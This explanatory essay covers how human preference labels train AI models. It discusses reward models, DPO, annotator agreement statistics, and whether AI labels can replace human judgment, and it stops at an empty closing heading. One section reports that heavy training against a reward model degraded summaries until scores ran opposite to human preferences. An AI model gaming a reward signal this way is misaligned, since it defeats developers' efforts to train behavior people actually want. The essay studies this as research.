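# Separating judgment from labor in the human feedback used to train AI models

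## How people's comparisons of answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its output. Chatbot developers use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush and then ran on into unrelated web text, whereas a model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped. Part of that further training uses people's comparisons of answers. An annotator, meaning a person who rates, compares or corrects model answers for training or testing, reads two answers to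 the same request and marks the better one. Many thousands of these marks shape how the model behaves.

An annotator who marks one answer as better than another does several kinds of work. Some of it is judging what makes an answer good, and some is reading and checking that another model might do just as well. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the mark is used afterward.

### Origins

The method began with tasks that didn't involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained models to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which is hard to score with a formula.

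*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred summaries from the smaller model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a wide range of requests, with a team of about 40 contractors, and produced InstructGPT. Labelers preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes to the data collection.

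### From a comparison to a trained model

The InstructGPT procedure became the template. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, then the pretrained model learned to imitate those answers, and the comparisons followed.

Suppose a user writes: "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The model produces two candidate answers. Answer A says in two plain sentences that ibuprofen is safe for everyone. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist, but does so in a long paragraph full of drug-class names. A is clearer, but B is more accurate, and an annotator marks B as better. The two answers and the label form a preference pair. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs,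 and ranking nine yields 36.

The label is relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative on the screen, not correct. A pair can still teach the model something when both answers are wrong.

A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices:

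P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores answer B at 1.2 and answer A at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that B beats A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

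Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. In the ibuprofen case, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose B and 1.17 if the annotator chose A, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better. The standard formula also makes a larger assumption, that all annotators share one underlying set of preferences, so it does not matter who supplied the label (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

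In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator takes part in this stage, and none of the approximately 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had a human label. The annotator's choice about ibuprofen therefore indirectly affects answers that the annotator never saw.

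That distance is a source of trouble, because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

For a prompt x and an answer y, π is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π_start is the probability the model gave it before this stage began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues varied β and asked labelers to judge the resulting summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

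*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It replaces each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula with the change in that answer's log-probability since the start of training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still uses a reward model, in order to score the answers the language model is currently producing rather than a fixed set of old pairs.

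### Inside one comparison

The annotator with the ibuprofen question first reads both answers, though B takes more effort, and then checks the facts, such as whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure drugs. Next, the annotator applies the criteria in the guidelines, for instance that an answer should use clear language and should not mislead. These criteria conflict here, so the annotator has to weigh them against each other before recording a choice. Some interfaces offer a scale for how much better the preferred answer is, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a simple choice of one answer before training.

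Weighing may be the step where the annotator's own evaluation matters most, depending on the guidelines. The instructions Ouyang and colleagues published for their final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They make an exception for an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes domains, which include medical advice. Under these rules the annotator should choose answer B and has little left to weigh.

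When the same team collected its training labels, however, it told annotators to put helpfulness first. An annotator following that order could have defended choosing A, reversing the label after the same reading and fact-checking. So in this case the people who wrote the instructions decided what counted as better, and the annotator applied their decision. Annotators decide for themselves only in cases that the rules do not settle, where the team advises them to "use your best judgment" and to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

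### Judgment and labor

Judgment is the part of a label that decides what counts as a better answer, or supplies evidence that the instructions and available models lack. Labor is the part that a model with the same instructions and tools could supply without changing what the trained model learns.

These definitions sort the parts of a label by what they contribute, not by how much difficulty or skill they involve. Reading two long answers is tiring, but it is labor if a model can read them just as well. Checking the claim about ibuprofen is labor if a model with a search tool would find the same warning, but it is judgment if the annotator is a pharmacist who knows of a risk that is in neither the guidelines nor any available model. Weighing clarity against accuracy is judgment when the guidelines don't cover it. Once someone has written a rule that decides the case, applying the rule is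 labor, and the person who wrote it has exercised the judgment.

The line between judgment and labor also moves as models improve. In 2022, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given, and GPT-3 did so in 41%. A model like that would have been a poor substitute for a person checking facts. Once a model can check facts reliably, that step becomes labor, even though the annotator's task hasn't changed. But even if a model becomes very good at predicting how people would weigh clarity against accuracy, somebody still has to decide whose weighting the trained model should follow.

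### Three tests of replaceability

An AI label is a preference or grade that a language model gives in place of a person. Researchers can test whether it is an adequate replacement at three points in the pipeline, and each test asks for more than the one before:

1. The AI label matches the human label on the same preference pair.
2. A reward model that learns from AI labels predicts people's choices on new pairs as accurately as one that learns from human labels.
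3. The language model that comes out of training on AI labels behaves as well as the one that comes out of training on human labels.

For the first test the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. It can flatter them, since two labelers who never looked at the answers would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

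where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a model compare 100 pairs of medical answers, each picks the left-hand answer half of the time, and they agree on 88 pairs. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.76. Now suppose they review 100 single answers and flag the dangerous ones. Each flags 10, but only four of those are the same. They also agree on the 84 answers that neither flags, so raw agreement is again 88%. Chance agreement is higher, at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. Although raw agreement is the same in both cases, the person and the model disagree about 12 of the 16 answers that at least one of them flagged as dangerous.

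The first test also has formal versions. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn, with an allowance for the model's lower cost, and supports replacing the annotators if the model wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) covers projects in which different people label different items. It swaps one human label in a panel for an AI label and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel is no worse than in the all-human one. About 100 items are often enough.

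Passing such a test does not guarantee a good trained model, because the agreement rate counts mismatches without regard to where they fall. If the 12 mismatches among the 100 medical pairs are scattered at random, they largely cancel out in the reward model. If the AI label favored a clear answer over an accurate one in all 12, the reward model learns to reward clarity at the expense of accuracy, and reinforcement learning then produces more answers of that kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about systematic bias in human labels and illustrates it with a small calculation. If a bias moves the preference probability for a pair from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will move the score difference from zero to about 0.12. Collecting more labels with the same bias would not remove this difference.

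Checking a reward model's accuracy may reveal little of the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of a public set of preference pairs and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for one reward model and about 33% for another. Which labels were swapped also mattered. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% that were closest calls nearly destroyed it.

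Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The benefit shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, although the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising. The reward models were small, and Wu measured the quality of their picks with the model trained on unswapped labels, not with human judgments. Wu also did not train a language model on the scores.

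Two equally accurate reward models may not produce equally good language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model initially gives. A reward model could rank every answer correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and still make training slow. In experiments reported in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, results also dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, and a top benchmark score often did not help.

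Errors can be harmless too. Reward models with *RewardBench 2* scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models when the starting points matched. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified kind of model, that some errors even speed up training. For example, too low a score for a mediocre answer can keep the language model from settling on it. A set of AI labels might therefore fail the second test by a few points and still pass the third, so the three tests are not necessarily in order of difficulty. The third is still the one that the definition of labor requires, and it takes a lot of computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a single model of 6.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, and comparing human with AI labels requires at least two such runs.

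## Three roles an annotator's label can play

A developer needs a standard of good behavior to judge whether a model trained on AI labels behaves as well as one trained on human labels, and somebody has to set that standard. In the ibuprofen example, the annotator might mark answer B as better because the company's guidelines put accuracy first. Another annotator might choose B because they know it is medically right, and a third because, as a member of the public, they want chatbots to be careful about medicines. All three would record the same label. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that these are different contributions and that developers rarely make clear which one they are asking for.

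### Extension, evidence and authority

In the role that Coyne calls extension, annotators try to label cases as the designers would if they had time. Designers who disagree with a label can overrule it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The developers used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff in choosing annotators, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

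Labels can also serve as evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in this category. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not screen them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

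Annotators with authority have standing to decide, so their decision is itself a reason for designers to act, even if the designers think it mistaken. Evidence gives designers a reason to believe something, but they still have to work out what to do about it. A lone contractor has no such standing. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company consents to their authority, so that they act as a "mini-legislature". Coyne answers the objection that annotators are accountable to the company that set up the process by arguing that governments, too, create independent agencies to supervise the government.

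Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels, as Coyne sets out:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' verdicts | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels, or measure agreement among annotators | A single majority label is usually enough |
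| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among annotators | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither check | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither check | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

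Agreement among annotators is a sign of quality only when there is a single right answer. If the aim is to learn what a population thinks, a 60–40 split may be the finding, and a developer who drops the dissenters as unreliable loses it.

Some of these roles conflict with each other. A company cannot pick annotators because they agree with its designers and then present their labels as the public's decision, because such a decision must be independent of the designers. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority are more compatible. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random.

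Coyne finds a milder confusion in the InstructGPT instructions, which told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, community standards or personal conviction. Coyne suggests such vagueness may partly explain low agreement among annotators, but does not test the idea. A company can also weaken accountability by crediting annotators with a decision it still controls, because it then appears to hand over responsibility that it still has.

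Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. The designers can settle a chatbot's tone, since it is their product, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. Deciding whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, and deciding whether a word is offensive requires evidence about opinion. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election is a matter for authority, even though who won is a factual question, because a refusal to answer affects the public. In the ibuprofen comparison, people with medical knowledge would rate the accuracy of the two answers, and the designers could rate their style. This would leave open how much accuracy should count against clarity, and Coyne says that such conflicts raise the same choice among extension, evidence and authority.

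### What a model could take over

Coyne discusses AI feedback only briefly and does not work out when a model could replace annotators in each role, though the definitions of the roles affect the answer.

An annotator in the extension role stands in for the designers, so a model is an adequate substitute if it predicts the designers' verdicts at least as well as the annotator does. The designers can check this by labeling a set of pairs themselves, including hard ones, and comparing how well the model and the annotators match their labels. The 75% cutoff for InstructGPT roughly indicates the standard in 2022. Almost all of the annotator's work is labor, because the judgment belongs to the designers. An exception is the occasional case that prompts an annotator to ask the designers about something they had not considered. A replacement would have to notice such cases and refer them to the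 designers instead of quietly settling them.

When a label serves as evidence about facts, whether a model can replace the annotator depends on what the model knows or can look up, as with the pharmacist who knows of an unlisted risk. Agreement with crowdworkers would be a poor test of the model, since both could be wrong. A developer would need to establish the correct answers some other way.

Opinion is a harder case because a model can have a lot of second-hand evidence about it. Coyne notes that a model applying written principles draws on its pretraining data for the meaning of the words and for intuitions about how to apply them. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024) tested predictions of political preferences using participants' choices among policy proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On choices held out from training, the models did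 better than a rule that assumed people always support the proposals of the candidate closest to their stated orientation. Adding a model's predictions to a random sample of people also gave a more accurate estimate of the population's preferences than the sample alone, but this method still needed the sample. Opinions about chatbot answers may be harder to predict than opinions about policy, where a person's politics is a strong clue.

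A model that accurately predicts a panel's vote has information about the panel, but the authority to decide remains with the members. This extends an argument about government in Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Someone may know better than others what should be done, but it does not follow that this person may rule them. Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A reply to Estlund, Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), holds that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory claim to authority than "because there are more of us".

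Even someone who agrees with Estlund might think that a good enough prediction serves the same purpose as a real vote. Suppose 500 randomly chosen people would vote 310 to 190 that a chatbot should decline to recommend a political party, and a model predicts this result exactly. The company would train the same chatbot either way. If the panel's only purpose was to match the chatbot to public preferences, convening it would add expense without any benefit.

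The objection succeeds on that assumption, but the assumption treats the panel as a source of evidence about opinion. Coyne lists several possible grounds for authority, including consent, fairness, democratic representation and good results. An accurate prediction secures at most the good results. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that even accurate AI proxies fall short because nobody has authorized them, the people they represent take no part and cannot change their minds along the way, and the losing side has less reason to accept the outcome. A better model might partly answer the point about changing minds by predicting how people would vote after a discussion, but more accuracy would not address the other points. The paper concedes that less is at stake in norms for chatbots than in formal political decisions, so a company could reasonably rely on a forecast for minor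 questions and convene people for contested ones.

The company would also need some people to check whether the forecast was good. A model that predicted last year's panel well may fail on a new issue or after opinion has shifted, and the obvious way to find out is to ask another panel.

A panel can, however, hand the labor to a model and keep the authority. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body chooses the principles and a model applies them to particular answers. The model extends that body's judgment, much as a contractor extends the judgment of a company's researchers. Most existing annotators have no such authority to begin with. If a company selected its contractors for agreement with its own staff, replacing them with a model takes no decision away from the public.

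### Applying a rule or reporting an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw an older, partly overlapping distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one belief, which the guidelines spell out. A social media company needs this kind of data to train a model that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own beliefs and the data preserves the differences, as in a survey.

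Prescriptive annotation corresponds closely to extension, and descriptive annotation to evidence about opinion. Authority has no counterpart, since descriptive annotation surveys what people believe without letting them decide anything. Expert evidence about facts does not fit either kind of annotation well. A pharmacist who corrects the guidelines is neither applying the belief written in them nor reporting one opinion among many.

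To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers.

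| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most relevant to whether annotators can be replaced. Its annotators were told that criteria existed and were given a definition, but they agreed with each other as little as annotators who were asked for their feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People with little guidance seem to have fallen back on their own views. With detailed guidelines, most of those differences disappeared, and the annotators' work was closer to labor than to judgment.

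The experiment included only people, so it doesn't show whether a model could have done that remaining work. Rules are also easier to write for a yes-or-no question about a short post than for a choice between two long answers with different faults. Agreement of 94% shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines describe hate speech well. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing down the chosen belief, because outsiders can then read and challenge it. They add that no guidelines cover every case, so some personal judgment always remains.

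One difficulty with descriptive annotation is that a representative picture of opinion on a single item requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Another difficulty is that when an annotator disagrees with the others, researchers cannot tell from the label alone whether that person holds a different belief or made a mistake.

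### Random errors and shared errors

A simple model shows what random mistakes do to a set of labels. Let p be the share of labels that would favor answer B over answer A if nobody made a mistake, and let each label flip with probability e, whichever way it pointed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model for preference pairs. B receives a recorded vote either from an annotator who favors B and whose label does not flip, or from one who favors A and whose label does:

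observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

observed rate − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the observed rate falls on the same side of one half as p. If 80% of annotators favor B and 20% of labels flip, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, so B keeps its majority with a smaller lead. At e = 0.5 the observed rate is one half whatever people prefer, so the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the flip rate in most real annotation between 5% and 20%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time and corrected for it, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%, since half of random answers match the person's preference.

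The formula also shows why dissent is hard to interpret. An observed rate of 70% could mean that 70% of people prefer B and nobody made a mistake, or that everyone prefers B and 30% of the labels were recorded wrongly. A developer studying opinion should preserve the minority labels in the first case and correct for them in the second. Liu and colleagues describe a statistical approach that gives each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula so that a reliable annotator's choices follow the scores more closely. This treats annotators as better or worse observers of one shared ranking. If their values differ, Liu and colleagues say, the statistician must first decide what to estimate, such as an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each person's preference.

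Random flips have a cost even though the majority survives. They pull every preference toward a tie, and *ROPO* (2024) shows that the preference probability DPO learns moves by 2e × |p − 1/2|, which is 0.12 in the example above. In Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Chowdhury and colleagues remove this bias by changing the penalty, or loss, that DPO minimizes:

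corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(label as recorded) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. The method requires a value for e, which developers have to tune in practice. It also needs more data, because the theoretical upper limit on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), or 1.67 when 20% of labels flip. That limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so bringing it back to its original value takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

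Developers can also collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. If voters are independent and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty. For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is:

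10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority is right about 84% of the time, and with eleven annotators about 92%. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. In the extension role, the correct answer is the designers' verdict, and when labels are evidence about facts, it is the truth. Annotators who exercise authority over a question with no correct answer are not estimating anything, so the theorem is no reason to add more of them.

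Annotators who never meet can still fail to be independent, making the same mistakes because they read the same instructions, share a language and its concepts, or lack the same information. Dietrich and List (2004) analyze this problem for courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because voting removes mistakes in reading the evidence but not faults in the evidence itself.

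The same limit applies to preference labels. Suppose the available information points to the wrong answer in 20% of a set of medical comparisons, perhaps because the guidelines omit a drug interaction that no annotator knows about. Each annotator follows the available information correctly five times out of six. An individual annotator is then right 70% of the time, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.70. A majority of five is right about 78% of the time, and adding more annotators cannot raise this above 80%. On the misleading pairs, extra labels increase the error rate, from 83% for one annotator to 96% for a majority of five.

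The choice between people and models depends on whether their errors are independent, as well as on their individual accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and repeats its mistakes stays at 80% however often a developer asks it. Five independent annotators, each less accurate than the model, can reach 84% together. But that advantage can disappear if the annotators share a blind spot, and a single pharmacist who knows about the missing drug interaction may then help more than many additional labels from either source.

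## How often annotators agree and why they differ

A developer deciding whether to pay for several labels on each pair of answers needs to know how often annotators disagree and why. Researchers study this by giving the same pair to several people. Mismatches are easier to count than to explain. A mismatch may come from a slip, a real difference of view, or a request that nobody could interpret with confidence.

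### Early agreement rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that OpenAI researchers chose the same output as their hired labelers only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. According to the paper, a model can fit such labelers' ratings well even if the ratings don't capture what matters.

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers more closely, giving regular feedback, discussing disagreements in video calls and dismissing the lowest performers. On a sample of pairs where chance agreement would be 50%, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had set the criteria, agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other across the training data (72%).

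Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have brought out details that someone had missed, which would correct a failure of labor. It may also have led the researchers to agree on how to weigh accuracy against coverage. Their instructions listed qualities in rough order of importance, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions".

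Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates for InstructGPT. The contractors who labeled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce unusually high agreement. The contractors did share many preferences, since reward models trained on some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose labels were used in training.

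### Rates in recent datasets

Agreement varies widely in datasets from 2025 and 2026, partly because the tasks differ. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compared the responses of AI agents handling personal information and agreed 78.1% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61. Annotators for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56.0% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but works for any number of labelers, was 0.12. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people compare each of 1,000 pairs for helpfulness and found an alpha of 0.25.

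The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement. Five annotators compared 120 pairs for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) and had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68.

Filtering out labels that disagree has an even larger effect on measured agreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They report a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Similar filtering gave 0.88 for an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, while the unfiltered helpfulness ratings in the related HelpSteer2 data give 0.39. Annotators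 compared answers directly for HelpSteer2-Preference and rated them separately for HelpSteer2, but the gap is so large that filtering probably accounts for much of it.

### What divides annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examines individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose labels had been public only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, who could call a tie or mark either answer as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. For HelpSteer2, the paper treats a one-point difference between the two answers' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

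One study counted a pair of answers as divided if its annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all of them had marked only ties or slight preferences. Annotators were divided on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, agreeing with a kappa of just under 0.6. The table shows how often each cause occurred. The columns add up to about 160% because a pair could have several causes. The last column applies the definitions of judgment and labor and is not part of the original taxonomy.

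| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | A gap in the instructions |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Judgment |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Judgment |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Judgment |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% | Judgment, or a gap if the reader is unknown |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Judgment |
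| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Judgment or labor |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Judgment |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Judgment |
| Errors, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% | Mostly labor |

Differences in response length were the most common cause of disagreement. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. An annotator who likes detail and one who likes brevity can both read carefully and still choose differently. A company could turn this choice from judgment into labor by setting a length policy for annotators to apply.

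Disagreements over refusals involve more than taste. When a prompt asked how to design a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model declined and the other responded enthusiastically. Choosing between these responses requires deciding what a chatbot should help with, so an annotator who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily overlooked anything.

Annotators can also disagree because a request is underspecified. When told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Extra labels would show which reading is more popular among annotators, but not what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own data, since their labelers had not written the prompts and could misread the user's intention. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a general taxonomy of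 annotator disagreement, adds that causes of disagreement interact, because people from different backgrounds may resolve an ambiguity in systematically different ways.

Missed errors are mostly failures of labor, because a careful reader or a model with a search tool could catch many of them. Some judgment is still involved, since two annotators may notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

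Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotator error. Their taxonomy supports this only indirectly, because they inferred the causes from the text of the answers and did not ask the annotators. When two answers differ in length, for example, annotators may disagree for some other reason, including a mistake.

The share of divided pairs is weaker evidence still. Suppose that all four annotators of a pair always had the same preference, that nobody used ties, and that 12% of labels flipped at random. The share of pairs with at least one dissenting label would be:

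1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴ = 0.40

This is close to the 39% in MultiPref, so random slips alone could produce about as many divided pairs.

### How models handle divided pairs

Whatever causes annotators to disagree, a developer would want a reward model to treat a divided pair differently from a clear one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated strong disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every label separately did not help, with scores of 0.44 and 0.49.

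The researchers then built a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer. They trained it to match the share of annotators who had chosen each option, such as a tie or a significant preference. Its AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but it would still miss many divided pairs. It predicted people's choices as accurately as the standard model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a model judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs with a clear human preference, 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators were divided, and only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The judge therefore had some ability to detect answers of similar quality, but it treated divided pairs much like clear ones.

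On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. When both answers refused, it usually chose one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that did not. In a separate test with underspecified requests, it gave answers that covered several readings an average score of 8.5 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.9. A developer who replaced annotators with this judge would adopt a policy on refusals and clarifying questions without having chosen one. A high rate of agreement with majority labels would not reveal this, because those labels also leave out the dissent.

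### Stable preferences or noise

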